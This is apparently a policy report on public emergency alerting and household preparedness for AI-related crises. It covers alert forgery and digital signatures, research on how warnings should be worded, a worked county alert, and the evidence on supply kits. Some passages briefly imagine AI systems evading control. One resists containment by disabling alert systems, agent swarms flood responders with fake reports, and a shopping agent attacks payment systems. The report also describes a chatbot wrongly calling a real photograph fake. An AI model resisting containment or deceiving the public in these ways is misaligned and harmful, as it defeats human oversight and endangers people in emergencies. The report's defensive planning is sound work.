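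FEMA was probably right to go ahead with the test. It had a reserve date, 3 December, in case of severe weather or a real emergency, but believers could have taken a postponement as proof that the government was hiding something.

PeakMetrics, a monitoring company, estimated that suspected bots wrote only about 30% of the conspiratorial posts about the outages. Sabin compares these with other posts for just one outage, at the software company Workday, where suspected bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the others, which is not a large difference. The lack of an explanation may have mattered more, as speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day of its outage. Distrust also varied between communities, and ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026) reports that the rumours drew on distrust among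 Spanish speakers.

### What an AI emergency would add

An attacker, or an AI system resisting containment, might disable the alerting system deliberately, whereas a storm damages the masts and power lines that happen to be in its path. Clint Osborn, a Washington, D.C. emergency official quoted by the FCC, said that one of the most damaging effects of a cyber incident is being unable to send alerts at all. Officials who cut a region's phone network to contain a runaway system would also lose cell broadcast there, just when people most needed an explanation. They should therefore plan to send the alert first, unless the delay would be too dangerous.

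An intruder who controlled an authorised sender's computer could issue alerts that passed every technical check. A swarm of AI agents could also produce thousands of false reports, each slightly different and aimed at a particular town. The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a January 2025 exercise in which participants considered a similar problem with emergency calls. A fire service that had received nine fake calls about burning buildings would have to decide how many engines to send to the tenth.

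Fakes can also make people doubt things that are true. After a cargo plane crashed in Louisville in November 2025, AI-generated videos and articles spread before investigators had begun collecting the wreckage. *AI-powered software is helping misinformation spread online after disasters* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, then wrongly claimed that a real photograph of Kentucky's governor among the debris came from an earlier disaster. A year later, Grok correctly told a user that no blackout was planned, but a person in an emergency cannot know whether its answer is right.

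Most people will probably still obey a loud official alert on their phone, because they can see it didn't come from a stranger on social media. They are more likely to be misled in the hours afterwards, when they look for further instructions. Grist's *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* cites a US government study of a 2017 California flood, in which one inaccurate map on Twitter set off an unnecessary mass evacuation.

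### Which remedies would help

A battery radio is the best fallback for an ordinary household. It works without the internet, a mobile network or mains power, and *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026) notes that it is already on the government's list for emergency kits. It is useful only if a station with backup power is still broadcasting, and most radios cannot wake their owners. People therefore need to know beforehand which station to turn on if their phones and lights fail together. Radio is also the channel that intruders have hijacked repeatedly, so the new security rules for stations matter.

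Digital signatures would make forgery harder. American stations must already reject internet alerts with an invalid signature, and the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) proposes that they also reject alerts with no signature. This would probably cause few problems, since only 23 of the 20,682 stations and systems that took part in the 2023 test reported trouble with the signature. The public could comment on the proposal until the end of September.

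Signing alerts in the daisy chain is much harder because stations pass them along as sound. Advisers to the FCC calculated in 2018 that a signature could add 8.6 seconds, and each station in the chain might add that delay again, for a total of about 34 seconds after four stations. That would matter for an earthquake warning but hardly for a failure of card payments. More seriously, stations would need the internet to get up-to-date certificates for checking the signatures, so a long internet outage could lead them to reject genuine alerts. Stations should be able to keep using stored certificates during an outage, even though an attacker could then use a stolen one for longer.

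Signatures show who sent a message, but not whether it is true. The false Hawaii alert came from an authorised sender. Signatures also protect the station's equipment but not the listener, who cannot check the signature on a screenshot.

Governments need at least one channel that does not share the others' weaknesses. The FCC considered phasing out the daisy chain but decided to keep it after emergency communications officials said that the broadcast network has hardened transmission paths to over 90% of the population. This seems right, because the daisy chain does not depend on the internet and is worth keeping for emergencies in which the internet fails. Sirens and loudspeaker vans are useful for the same reason, particularly where few people listen to the radio.

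People need a place they already know where they can check a doubtful message. Britain lists current and past alerts on a government website, so a resident can see whether a screenshot matches a real one. The FCC has proposed giving each alert a universal identification number to prevent duplicates, which could also help people look alerts up. But a website requires a connection, and phone lines can fill quickly, as they did in Hawaii. Authorities should also name a radio station and a physical place, such as a fire station or library. Switzerland already designates emergency meeting points where residents can get information when phones fail. These sources would be slow, but a distant forger would find them very hard to imitate.

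### No category for AI

None of the main American, British or EU alerting schemes has a category for an AI emergency. American alerts have codes for dozens of events, from avalanches to failures of the 911 emergency number, but none for AI or even cyberattacks. Officials would have to use a general code, such as "civil emergency message". The Common Alerting Protocol, the international format that IPAWS uses, has broad categories such as infrastructure, health and security. The EU's standard for phone alerts grades them mainly by severity, and Britain's system covers any nearby danger to life.

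This is mostly sensible, because officials should be able to issue alerts, like all-hazards plans, before they know the cause of an emergency. The FCC is considering symbols that match the type of emergency, and a symbol for the immediate hazard, such as a crossed-out tap, would be more useful than one for AI.

Officials need prepared messages for effects that existing alert codes cover poorly, such as a regional payment outage or a deliberate shutdown of the phone network. They also need a message that tells people to ignore a forged alert and explains where to verify the next one.

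## Wording an emergency warning

An alert can reach every phone in a region and still fail if people don't understand it, don't believe it or don't realize it applies to them. Researchers have studied these failures since the 1950s, mostly after storms, floods and industrial accidents.

### From hearing to acting

In 1990 Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, two American disaster researchers, described the steps between a warning and a response. A person hears the warning, understands it, believes it, recognizes that it applies to them, decides what to do and does it. Suppose power and card payments fail across three counties on a Friday afternoon, and the authorities send an alert. A visitor might not know which county she is in. A shopkeeper might think the alert is a scam. A retired couple might believe it but assume it concerns only businesses, and a nurse might want to stay off the roads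 but have to collect her children. People can skip steps, and new information often makes them start again.

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, look more closely at the decision. Once people have received, noticed and understood a warning, their response depends on how they see the threat, the possible actions, and the authorities and other people involved. They then typically work through five questions:

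- Is there a real threat?
- Do I need to protect myself?
- What could I do?
- Which option is best?
- Do I need to do it now?

A very trusted or powerful source can sometimes get people to leave an area without answering any of these questions. Otherwise, each question a warning leaves open gives people a reason to stop and look for more information. Notices about contaminated water, for example, often tell people to boil their drinking water but don't say whether they also need boiled water for making ice, brushing their teeth or rinsing vegetables.

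Lindell and Perry found that people's beliefs about an action, such as whether it works, sometimes matter more than their beliefs about the danger, so a warning needs to do more than frighten people.

### Checking before acting

Most people look for confirmation before they act on a warning, a behaviour researchers call "milling". They turn on the news, phone relatives or watch what the neighbours are doing. Those who confirm a warning may be more likely to follow it, but they also act later, which may be too late in a fast emergency.

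In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) studied milling after a September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado, by surveying 496 people who had received a phone alert. The first alert told people to check local media. About a third of residents had been doing so before it arrived, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it. People who received a message with a web link started avoiding flooded areas sooner than those who did not, but the links weren't assigned at random, so this doesn't prove that they helped. How frightened people felt was unrelated to how quickly they acted.

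Even an emergency manager in one of the team's focus groups admitted that they would probably look for more information before taking shelter. Officials should expect this and tell people where to check. In an AI emergency, people might otherwise ask a chatbot or search social media, where they could easily find a forgery.

### Panic and shortages

Officials sometimes soften or delay a warning because they fear it will cause panic. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, the Texas state government decided against a general evacuation warning partly for this reason and left the decision to local governments. But decades of research have found that panic, meaning wild flight without regard for others, is rare in disasters. Lindell and Perry conclude that when people respond badly, the cause is more often poor information than poor thinking. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti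 and Peek, 2000) also treats as myths several common beliefs about how the public reacts to nuclear accidents.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a useful test of how people respond to warnings, because radiation frightens people and officials gave confusing advice. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people within 15 miles left, far more than he had intended, but most went calmly, by car, to stay with relatives or friends.

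False reassurance can be much more dangerous. After the Nevado del Ruiz volcano in Colombia erupted in November 1985, a national broadcast told people there was no cause for alarm. Hours later a mudflow destroyed the town of Armero, killing more than 20,000 people.

A rush on supplies is different from panic and much more common. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Drivers hurried to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Each driver had a sensible reason to hurry, because everyone else was hurrying too. It might have helped to tell drivers when deliveries would resume, but an appeal not to panic would have been useless. If card payments failed, people could rush to withdraw cash in the same way, so officials should be careful about advising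 them to do so.

### What to include, and in what order

Bean and colleagues recommend that a warning cover its source, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take. In 2013 they ran seven online experiments with 2,012 people and one laboratory experiment with 155. Participants read mock phone alerts, most of them about a radiation hazard, then rated how well they understood them and said what they would do.

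In one experiment, 468 people read either a complete alert or one with an element missing. The table gives the percentage in each group who scored in the upper half of the scale.

| Version of the alert | Understood what to do | Understood the risk | Took it personally | Would look for more information first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |
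| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No place | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No action | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |

The action to take is the most important part of a warning. Without it, people had little idea how to protect themselves and were more likely to delay. The hazard also matters because it gives people a reason to act. Surprisingly, alerts without a source scored slightly better than complete ones, but this is a poor reason to leave the source out. Participants already knew they were reading a researcher's mock alert, whereas someone in a real AI emergency would need to tell an official message from a fake.

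Longer alerts worked better in the laboratory. Of the people who read a 1,380-character alert, 80% scored in the upper half for understanding, compared with 33% of those who read a standard 90-character alert. They were also less likely to look for more information before acting (29%, compared with 54%). The groups were small, and people in a laboratory have time to read. START's *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* describes follow-up research by some of the same team, in which some focus group participants found 1,380 characters too long. In that research, 280-character alerts did better than alerts of 90 or 140.

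Longer alerts may especially help people understand unfamiliar dangers. With 90-character alerts, 51% of people who read about a tsunami scored in the upper half for understanding, but only 28% of those who read about radiation did. With 1,380-character alerts, the figures were 74% and 62%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people know less about AI agents than about tsunamis, so a short alert about AI would probably have the same problem as one about radiation.

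The evidence on the order of information is weaker. For 90-character alerts, Bean and colleagues found a slight advantage in giving the source first, then the action, hazard, place and time, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers of the longest alerts disliked getting detailed instructions before they knew what had happened. START found that 280-character alerts worked better in the order source, hazard, place, time and action than in the standard American order, which puts the source last. Officials should probably name themselves, briefly say what has happened, and then give instructions, unless people have only seconds to act.

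American phone alerts can now hold 360 characters, but officials have made poor use of the space. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of alerts contained all five elements. According to figures FEMA presented for the period to April 2022, 21.1% of the 360-character alerts were complete, compared with 2.9% of the 90-character ones. Barely half of the longer alerts named their source. This suggests that many officials need prepared wording as well as more space. *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels* (Sutton and Kuligowski, 2019) offers templates based on research. Agencies should also agree on terms. *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) found that wildfire alerts used inconsistent language to tell people to evacuate, even within a single state.

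### The CDC's rules and the case of masks

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a manual for officials who speak to the public in emergencies. The manual's introduction, *CERC* (2018), sets out six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first and being right can conflict, because the earliest information is often wrong. The Ethiopian Ministry of Health's COVID-19 training course, *Principles of Risk Communication*, resolves much of this conflict by defining accuracy to include saying what officials don't know and what they are doing to find out.

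American advice on masks in early 2020 is a good test of these principles. On 29 February, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks did not effectively protect the public from the virus and that health workers needed them. On 3 April, the CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the disease.

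Adams spoke early and gave people a clear instruction. But he was more certain than the evidence allowed, and his two reasons were hard to reconcile, since readers could reasonably ask why masks would protect nurses and not them. He could have said, "We don't yet know how much masks protect the public. Hospitals are running short of masks, so please leave them for health workers." The instruction would have been the same, and the April advice would not have contradicted it.

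That honesty might have had a drawback, because some people would have bought masks for even a small chance of protection. The reversal also did less immediate damage than one might expect. In a CDC survey a few days after the new advice, about 62% of adults who had left home in the previous week said they had worn a face covering, and by mid-May about 76% did. But critics quoted the February statement for years, and political disputes over masks make it difficult to tell how much it damaged trust. The case supports admitting uncertainty, though it doesn't show that doing so would have improved behaviour at the time.

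### A worked alert

Suppose that power and card payments failed in three invented counties, Arden, Marlow and Venn, at 2 p.m. on a Friday. Traffic lights are out, and mobile masts have a few hours of battery left. Investigators suspect that AI agents are responsible but have not confirmed it. Here is a poor alert, at 292 characters:

> CISA/ACEM ADVISORY: A suspected AI-enabled cyber incident is affecting critical infrastructure in this area. Rogue AI agents may be responsible. The situation may change. Do not panic. Residents should stay alert, limit non-essential activity and prepare for a long disruption. This advisory expires at 11:59 PM.

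A better one takes 350 characters:

> Arden County Emergency Management: Power and card payments are out in Arden, Marlow and Venn counties. We do not yet know why or for how long. Traffic lights are out, so avoid driving. Put off shopping if you can. If you need power for medical equipment, go to a fire station. Keep generators outdoors. Next update at 6 PM on 94.1 FM or at any fire station.

| Poor wording | Better wording | Reason for the change |
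|---|---|---|
| "CISA/ACEM" | The county office's full name | Many people don't recognise acronyms |
| "AI-enabled cyber incident impacting critical infrastructure" | "Power and card payments are out" | People can check this against what they see |
| "In this area" | Three named counties | More than a quarter of alert recipients in Boulder thought that a message with this phrase was not for them |
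| "Rogue AI agents may be responsible. Situation is fluid." | "We do not yet know why or for how long." | This admits uncertainty without offering a theory |
| "Do not panic" | Nothing | Panic is unlikely, and the phrase gives people nothing to do |
| "Remain vigilant, limit non-essential activity" | Four specific instructions | People can follow these without guessing what officials mean |
| "Expires 11:59 PM" | "Now" and "Next update 6 PM" | Readers may take an expiry time for the end of the danger |
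| No place to check | A radio station and fire stations | People can confirm the alert even if phones fail |

The instructions deal with dangers in the first few hours. Traffic accidents are more likely when the lights are out, and generators can kill people by filling a home with carbon monoxide. The alert asks people to put off shopping because many will be unable to pay, but it does not mention cash because doing so could start a rush to withdraw it. Officials would have to check that the fire stations had backup power before sending anyone there.

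START reported that phones could show up to 280 characters on one screen. On such a phone, the first screen would end just after the advice about medical equipment, so anyone who didn't scroll down would miss the advice on generators and the time of the next update. If officials expected many people to use generators, they should move the generator advice up. They could make room by cutting the sentence about shopping.

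### Whether to name AI

The alert should not mention AI if the cause is unconfirmed and knowing it would not change what people do. Mentioning AI would take up space, and people could lose time working out what a rogue agent is. It could also make the source less believable. In the focus groups, some people doubted that the Denver police knew anything about radiation. People might similarly doubt a county office that warned them of AI agents, but few would question its report of a power cut.

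A reasonable argument for naming AI is that if officials leave out their main suspicion and a journalist reports it an hour later, the public may conclude that the government hid it. Officials can reduce this risk by discussing the suspicion at the 6 p.m. briefing, where they have more room than in an alert. They could say that investigators were examining equipment failure, a human attacker and AI agents, and had not confirmed any of them. They should never deny a suspicion that they hold. If investigators became fairly sure that AI agents were responsible, "we do not yet know why" would be misleading, and later alerts should drop it.

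An alert should state the cause of an emergency if the cause affects what people should do. In the scenario by Mengesha and colleagues, copies of a popular shopping agent attack the payment system from people's phones. An alert should name the app and tell people to switch it off, which would be much more useful than a general warning about AI. If criminals were using cloned voices to imitate officials, an alert could read: "We will never phone you to ask for bank details."

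### Updates, corrections and the all-clear

Officials should give the next update at the promised time even if they have learned nothing new, because rumours can spread when people hear nothing. But phone alerts are loud, and people may turn them off if they get too many. Officials should send phone alerts only when people need to do something different, and give routine updates through radio, websites and notices at fire stations.

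A correction should go to everyone who received the mistaken message, by the same channels. It should state the error, the truth and what to do now: "At 2:10 PM we said tap water was unsafe. That was wrong. Tap water in all three counties is safe to drink." The word "cancelled" alone would leave people unsure whether the danger had passed or had never existed.

The all-clear is harder in an AI emergency because services may return before anyone knows whether a hostile system has survived. Officials should report on services and the cause separately:

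> Arden County Emergency Management: Power and card payments are working again in Arden, Marlow and Venn counties. You can drive and shop as usual. We do not yet know the cause, and services could fail again. Charge your phone tonight. The next update is at 9 AM Saturday on 94.1 FM.

This lets people go back to normal life without officials having to promise that the emergency is over. If power has returned to only one county, officials should name that county and repeat the instructions for the other two.

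### Languages and disability

When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, in May 1987, many residents missed the warnings on an English-language radio station because they listened to stations in Spanish. The tornado killed 30 people. A translation has to be ready when the English warning goes out, because people who wait an hour for it may miss their chance to act.

In 2023 the FCC decided that American phones should be able to show prepared alerts in the 13 most common languages after English, and in American Sign Language. Prepared alerts are useful only for events their writers expected, so a county would also need its own translations for a failure of card payments. Spanish usually takes more space than English, so a Spanish version of the 350-character alert would probably exceed the limit. The alert's writers should decide beforehand which sentence to cut, since a translator in a hurry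 might cut the wrong one.

American phone alerts have a distinctive vibration as well as a tone, which helps deaf people notice them. Blind people may rely on software that reads the text aloud, so a map or picture needs a written description. Short sentences and familiar words help people with intellectual disabilities and anyone who is tired or frightened. Officials also need to check that sign language interpreters are qualified. At a televised briefing before Hurricane Irma in September 2017, Manatee County in Florida used an interpreter who was not properly qualified, and deaf viewers saw him sign words such as "pizza" and "monsters".

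## Household guidance and supplies

An alert to stay at home and stop using tap water is much easier to obey if people already have water stored. Several governments now ask households to keep such supplies, though mainly for storms, power cuts and war.

### Britain's "Be Ready" campaign

On 22 October 2026 the British government launched "Be Ready", a three-year campaign that asks households to prepare for three days without normal services. The Cabinet Office announced it in *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK Preparing For Emergency?* describes the official checklist in more detail. Each person needs three litres of drinking water a day, nine in total, and food that requires no fridge or cooking. The list also includes a torch, a charged power bank, a battery or wind-up radio, a first-aid kit, essential medicines, warm clothing,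 some cash, and paper copies of important documents and phone numbers.

The campaign also encourages eligible people to join the Priority Services Register, a free scheme that helps gas, water and electricity companies identify customers who may need extra support.

Much of this advice dates from May 2024, when an earlier government launched a website called "Prepare". The new campaign was supposed to start earlier in 2026, under Keir Starmer, but his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, delayed it because he worried it would make a gloomy start to his premiership, according to The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026). When the guidance appeared online, no minister was due to speak about it. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, revealed the imminent launch only because journalists at a weapons factory asked him about resilience.

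Jean Coussins, who chairs a House of Lords committee on national resilience, criticised this caution in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. According to her article, the security minister told her committee in July that the government did not want to frighten people.

The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 adults between February and May. It found that 13% felt their household was "largely or totally" prepared for an emergency, and another 33% felt moderately prepared. It also found that 84% thought it important for the government to provide advice on household preparedness. Press coverage of the launch often reported that 13% of people feel prepared, which leaves out the moderately prepared. It also often reported that 84% want more information, but people can think advice is important and already have enough.

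In the survey, 37% of people said they had enough bottled water for three days. But based on the number of litres they reported, only 4% had three litres per person per day for that long, and 82% did not have enough for even one day. Food was less of a problem, since 60% had three days' worth that needed no cooking. Only 23% had a radio that would work without mains power, not counting radios in cars and phones. The campaign would therefore do more good by concentrating on water and radios than by reminding people to buy tinned food.

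### Whether the guidance names AI

The British launch notice mentions severe weather and wildfires, but not cyberattacks or AI. The campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), mentions cyberattacks but not AI. The press made the connection to AI, with The Straits Times listing it among the threats Britain faces.

It is harder to establish whether any other government's household guidance mentions AI. Press summaries of the Swedish, Norwegian and American advice do not mention it, but a summary could easily leave out a sentence about forged videos.

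This omission makes no difference to most of the checklist, because the supplies are useful whatever causes the emergency. Advice about information is an exception. Households could agree on a code word in case someone phones using a clone of a relative's voice, and could decide not to rely on a chatbot for emergency instructions. Both steps are free, and few people would think of them from reading advice about storms.

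### Three days or two weeks

Britain's three-day target matches the advice in France, Ireland and the Netherlands. In its March 2025 preparedness strategy, the European Commission also aims for households to have at least 72 hours of supplies. Swedish authorities recommend being self-sufficient for a week. The Independent's *Learn from ‘our Scandinavian neighbours’ about crises and war, ministers urged* reports that Norway, in its guide, asks as many people as possible to do the same, and that Sweden's brochure, *In Case of Crisis or War*, covers air raids and warning sirens as well as food.

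American guidance is less precise about how long supplies should last. FEMA recommends several days of food and water. The CDC's *National Preparedness Month* (2019) adds prescription medicines, identity and medical papers, and backup power for phones and medical devices.

Two people worried about AI have recommended keeping supplies for longer periods. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, thinks AI-powered attacks on power, banking, internet or water systems are plausible within a year and recommends two weeks of supplies, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. Charles Marino, a former adviser to the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested one to two weeks in a television interview on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber Preparedness* (2026).

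The difference is easiest to see with water. At three litres each per day, a family of four would need:

| Advice | Period | Water for four people |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and the EU's aim | 3 days | 36 litres |
| Sweden and Norway | 7 days | 84 litres |
| Marino | 7 to 14 days | 84 to 168 litres |
| Stuhlmüller | 14 days | 168 litres |

The smallest amount fits in 18 two-litre bottles and the largest in 84, which would weigh about 168 kilograms. Stuhlmüller's figure is even higher, at 212 litres for the family, because he allows a US gallon (3.8 litres) per person per day.

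Even three litres per person a day leaves very little for washing or flushing a toilet. It is close to the humanitarian minimum of 2.5 to 3 litres, which *Disaster preparedness and resilience at household level in Yangon, Myanmar* traces to experts' estimates. Earlier British advice described ten litres a day as "most comfortable", according to the consumer organisation Which?. At that rate, a family of four would need 120 litres for three days.

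*The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) explains that three days is usually chosen because emergency services may not reach everyone sooner. The emergency itself may last much longer. If an AI-aided attack hit many regions at once, help could take longer too, which is a good argument for the week's supplies advised in Scandinavia.

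The argument for two weeks of supplies is weaker. Tom's Guide notes that Stuhlmüller has not presented evidence for his one-year forecast. The extra days would also help only in much rarer emergencies. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 ended within a day in most places. A household with little money or space should start with three days of supplies and add more water before anything else. Two weeks makes more sense for people in remote places, who may wait longest for help.

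Some of Stuhlmüller's other recommendations are expensive. He suggests satellite internet for about $150 plus $10 a month on standby, and a battery and folding solar panel for $1,250. A larger system with a generator would cost about $5,000. If the $1,250 kit lasts ten years, it costs $125 a year. If there is also a 2% chance each year of an outage long enough to need it, the kit would have to be worth $6,250 to the household in each such outage to justify its cost. Someone who depends on an electric breathing machine might reasonably buy it, but most people would do better with a power bank.

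### What each item would help with

The table below covers the four kinds of AI emergency, but it includes loss of control only in cases where services fail temporarily. Its judgements are inferences from ordinary emergencies.

| Item | Cyberattack on services | Disease outbreak | Limited loss of control | Collapse of trusted information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Replaces the tap for as long as it lasts | Little use while taps work | Same as a cyberattack | Gives people time to check a report that tap water is unsafe |
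| Food that needs no cooking | Useful if shops, fridges or cookers fail | Reduces trips to crowded shops | Same as a cyberattack | Lets people stay out of a rush caused by a rumour |
| Cash | Useful if cards fail but shops stay open | Little use | Same as a cyberattack | Little use |
| Battery radio | Brings news without phones or internet | Little extra use while phones work | Especially useful if officials shut down networks | Offers a second source, unless someone has hijacked the station |
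| Torch and power bank | Provide light and a few phone charges, but cannot restore a network | Little use | Same as a cyberattack | Little use |
| Medicines | Cover a period when pharmacies are shut | Cover time at home, but do not treat the new disease | Same as a cyberattack | Little use |
| Paper phone numbers | Useful if a phone is dead but another works | Little use | Same as a cyberattack | Let people call back to check who phoned them |
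| Priority Services Register | Brings extra help if the utility can still deliver it | Little use | Same as a cyberattack, with the same limit | Little use |

Households need to have cash at home before an emergency, because cash machines may fail at the same time as card payments. The British survey found that 60% of people had at least £10 per person at home. That might buy a day or two of food if shops can open and give change. Small notes and coins are more useful than large notes because shops may not be able to give change.

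Cyberattacks can disrupt the supply of refrigerated food. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in refrigeration units at hundreds of French supermarkets, in some cases to 50°C, and ruined the food inside. Tom's Guide found no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. The attack might have forced people who buy fresh food every evening to shop elsewhere, but it would have had little effect on households with tinned food.

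The campaign advises people to write down the radio frequencies they rely on, according to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*. This takes little effort but is easy to forget, since most people now find stations by name on a phone.

Medicines are the hardest item to store. Hannah Cloke, a British professor who studies risk and resilience, recommends a month's supply, according to London Loves Business. Many patients could not save that much without a doctor's help, because prescriptions often cover only about a month. A week's supply is a more realistic minimum. In the British survey, 76% of people who take essential medicine had at least that much.

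The checklist is weakest for an outbreak. As NDTV Profit describes it, the list includes hand sanitiser and wet wipes but not masks, which would matter more than either if a disease spread through the air. Masks are cheap and light, and households that bought a box before an outbreak would not have to compete with hospitals for them during one.

People use many of these items when services fail. *Household disaster preparedness and information sources* surveyed households after a storm in New South Wales, Australia. Of those that lost power, 73% used a torch and 44% a battery radio, compared with 12% and 15% of those that kept it. But only 42% of all households had both a battery radio and the right batteries. About two-thirds of those without power also used candles, which can start fires, so using torches instead may prevent some harm.

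### Whether kits reduce harm

People can use a torch in a disaster without being better off for having it. Heagele (2016), in *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits*, reviewed the American evidence and found that nobody had properly tested how well kits work in the critical period after a disaster, and that experts had not agreed on what a kit should contain. She still thought officials should recommend kits while researchers looked for evidence that they work.

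Pickering and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later from a review of 31 articles and the advice in five countries. In 22 of the articles, researchers measured how prepared people were by whether they owned a kit. This assumes that kits work, so such studies cannot show that they do.

Later studies have compared people with and without supplies after real disasters. For *Does Preparedness Matter?* (2020), Clay, Goetschius and colleagues interviewed 1,114 New York City households 21 to 34 months after Superstorm Sandy. Having a kit, an evacuation plan or a supply of medication did not reduce the chance of a bad outcome. People with an evacuation plan had 2.4 times the odds of saying they had not recovered, and 1.4 times the odds of property damage. People with a supply of prescription medication had 2.3 times the odds of using medical services.

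The link between planning and damage may reflect existing risk rather than harm caused by planning, since people in homes likely to flood have more reason to make an evacuation plan, and people who store medicine are more likely to be ill. The outcomes were also a poor test of emergency kits, because supplies such as bottled water cannot prevent flooding. Kits are meant to provide water, food and news for the first three days, but the study did not report whether prepared families were less likely to go without them.

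*Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency* (Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,342 households after Hurricane Ian struck Florida to examine whether people with kits were less likely to leave home for medicine. It found no clear link. The odds of leaving were an estimated 27% higher with a kit, but the data were compatible with anything from 19% lower to twice as high. Among households with a chronically ill member, kits had no clear link with seeking medical care either. The researchers did not know which medicines the kits contained, so some may have lacked those the household needed, such as insulin for a diabetic.

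There is still a gap in the evidence on whether disaster kits help. In *Disaster preparedness kits ready or not?*, a study of flash floods in northern India, Maghelal and Arlikatti recommended kits but also called for research to demonstrate their benefits.

A better test would be fairly simple. A government could recruit several thousand households without kits in a hurricane zone and give kits to a random half. After the next storm, it could ask both groups about trips for supplies, calls for help and days without enough water. The households not given kits would be no worse prepared than before and could receive them at the end.

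Until someone does this, the case for kits depends mostly on common sense. People without running water clearly need something to drink, but it is uncertain how many households without supplies would run short, since neighbours share and authorities bring water. In a small local emergency, very few may run short. In a large AI emergency, neighbours would have the same problem and deliveries might be slow, so stored water should be more useful than it was in most of the disasters researchers have studied. That is a reason to keep some, but only weak support for spending thousands of dollars.

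### What campaigns change

In the British survey, which ended months before "Be Ready" began, only 23% remembered seeing or hearing any advice on preparedness in the previous year. Of those who also remembered where they had found it, 56% said they had acted on it, down from 63% in 2025. These figures suggest that about one adult in eight had acted on official or unofficial advice. The action could be as small as changing a plan, and people who remembered advice were probably more interested in preparedness to begin with.

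People's sense of how prepared they are has shown no obvious improvement in the two years since the "Prepare" launch. In both 2025 and 2026, 13% felt largely or totally prepared. The share with three days of food that needs no cooking fell from 66% to 60%, although the list of items in that question had changed. More encouragingly, fewer people thought they would need outside help within a day if their power, gas and water failed (25%, down from 32%), but the survey's figures on water suggest that many overestimate what they have.

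Sweden sent its updated brochure to households in 2024. According to Coussins, 82% of people surveyed afterwards welcomed the initiative and 63% planned to prepare more. The figures show that frank advice about war need not annoy the public, but many more people plan to buy water than actually buy it.

Giving people supplies seems to work better than telling them to buy some. *Disaster preparedness in families with children with special health care needs* (2016) tested an inexpensive starter kit with educational material. Ownership rose from 18% of families to 99.6%, but that may only reflect the kits handed out. More informatively, 38% of the families without a kit at the start had added items of their own by the end. The study measured what families owned, so it could not show whether the kits would help in a disaster or how long families would maintain them.

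Retailers reported higher sales of essential goods after the "Be Ready" campaign began, according to LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds*. But sales figures don't show who bought the goods. If most buyers were already well stocked, the campaign may have done little for the households that would run out first.

### The cost to poor households

In the official survey, 29% of people said lack of money had prevented them from preparing further. A YouGov poll of more than 1,000 parents, commissioned by the climate group Parents for Future, found that 29% would struggle to afford three days' food and bottled water. Among households with incomes under £25,000, the figure was 45%.

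A government spokesperson told LBC that people could take the steps slowly and that many were free. This is a fair reply for water, because filling clean bottles from the tap costs almost nothing, though people should replace the water every six months or so. It is also fair for writing down phone numbers and radio frequencies and joining the Priority Services Register. But a family that runs out of food money before payday cannot set aside three days of tinned food, even by buying it gradually, and would reasonably eat any it did store.

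It would be better to give those families the supplies. Britain has about 28 million households. If a basic kit with a wind-up radio, a torch and some food cost £20, giving one to each household in the poorest tenth would cost about £56 million, plus delivery. The £20 price is a guess, but the total would be small for a national programme, and food banks already reach many of these families.

Waste is another common worry, and 25% of people in the survey gave it as a reason for not doing more. Households can avoid most waste by storing food they normally eat, using the oldest first and replacing it on the next shopping trip.

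### Hoarding

Retailers fear that advice to stock up could empty the shelves. Jim Bligh of the British Retail Consortium told a parliamentary committee shortly before the launch that panic buying was "quite easy to generate", especially when officials name a product. He did not know whether shops would run out of water. His concern is reasonable, because toilet paper, pasta and cleaning products disappeared from many British shops in March 2020.

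But shoppers in March 2020 were reacting to an emergency that had already begun. Households that stock up in a quiet month have less reason to rush later, which leaves more for everyone else. A family of four that adds one two-litre bottle to its weekly shopping will have its 36 litres in 18 weeks, but if many families buy all 18 bottles on the same Saturday, shops will run out. The government therefore advises people to check what they already have and add missing items gradually, according to NDTV Profit. A two-week target would take 84 weeks at the same pace, so people who took it seriously would be more tempted to buy everything at once.

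This is also a reason not to delay a campaign until people seem ready for bad news. If ministers had kept waiting and then launched it during a frightening cyberattack, the same checklist could have caused the rush they were trying to avoid.

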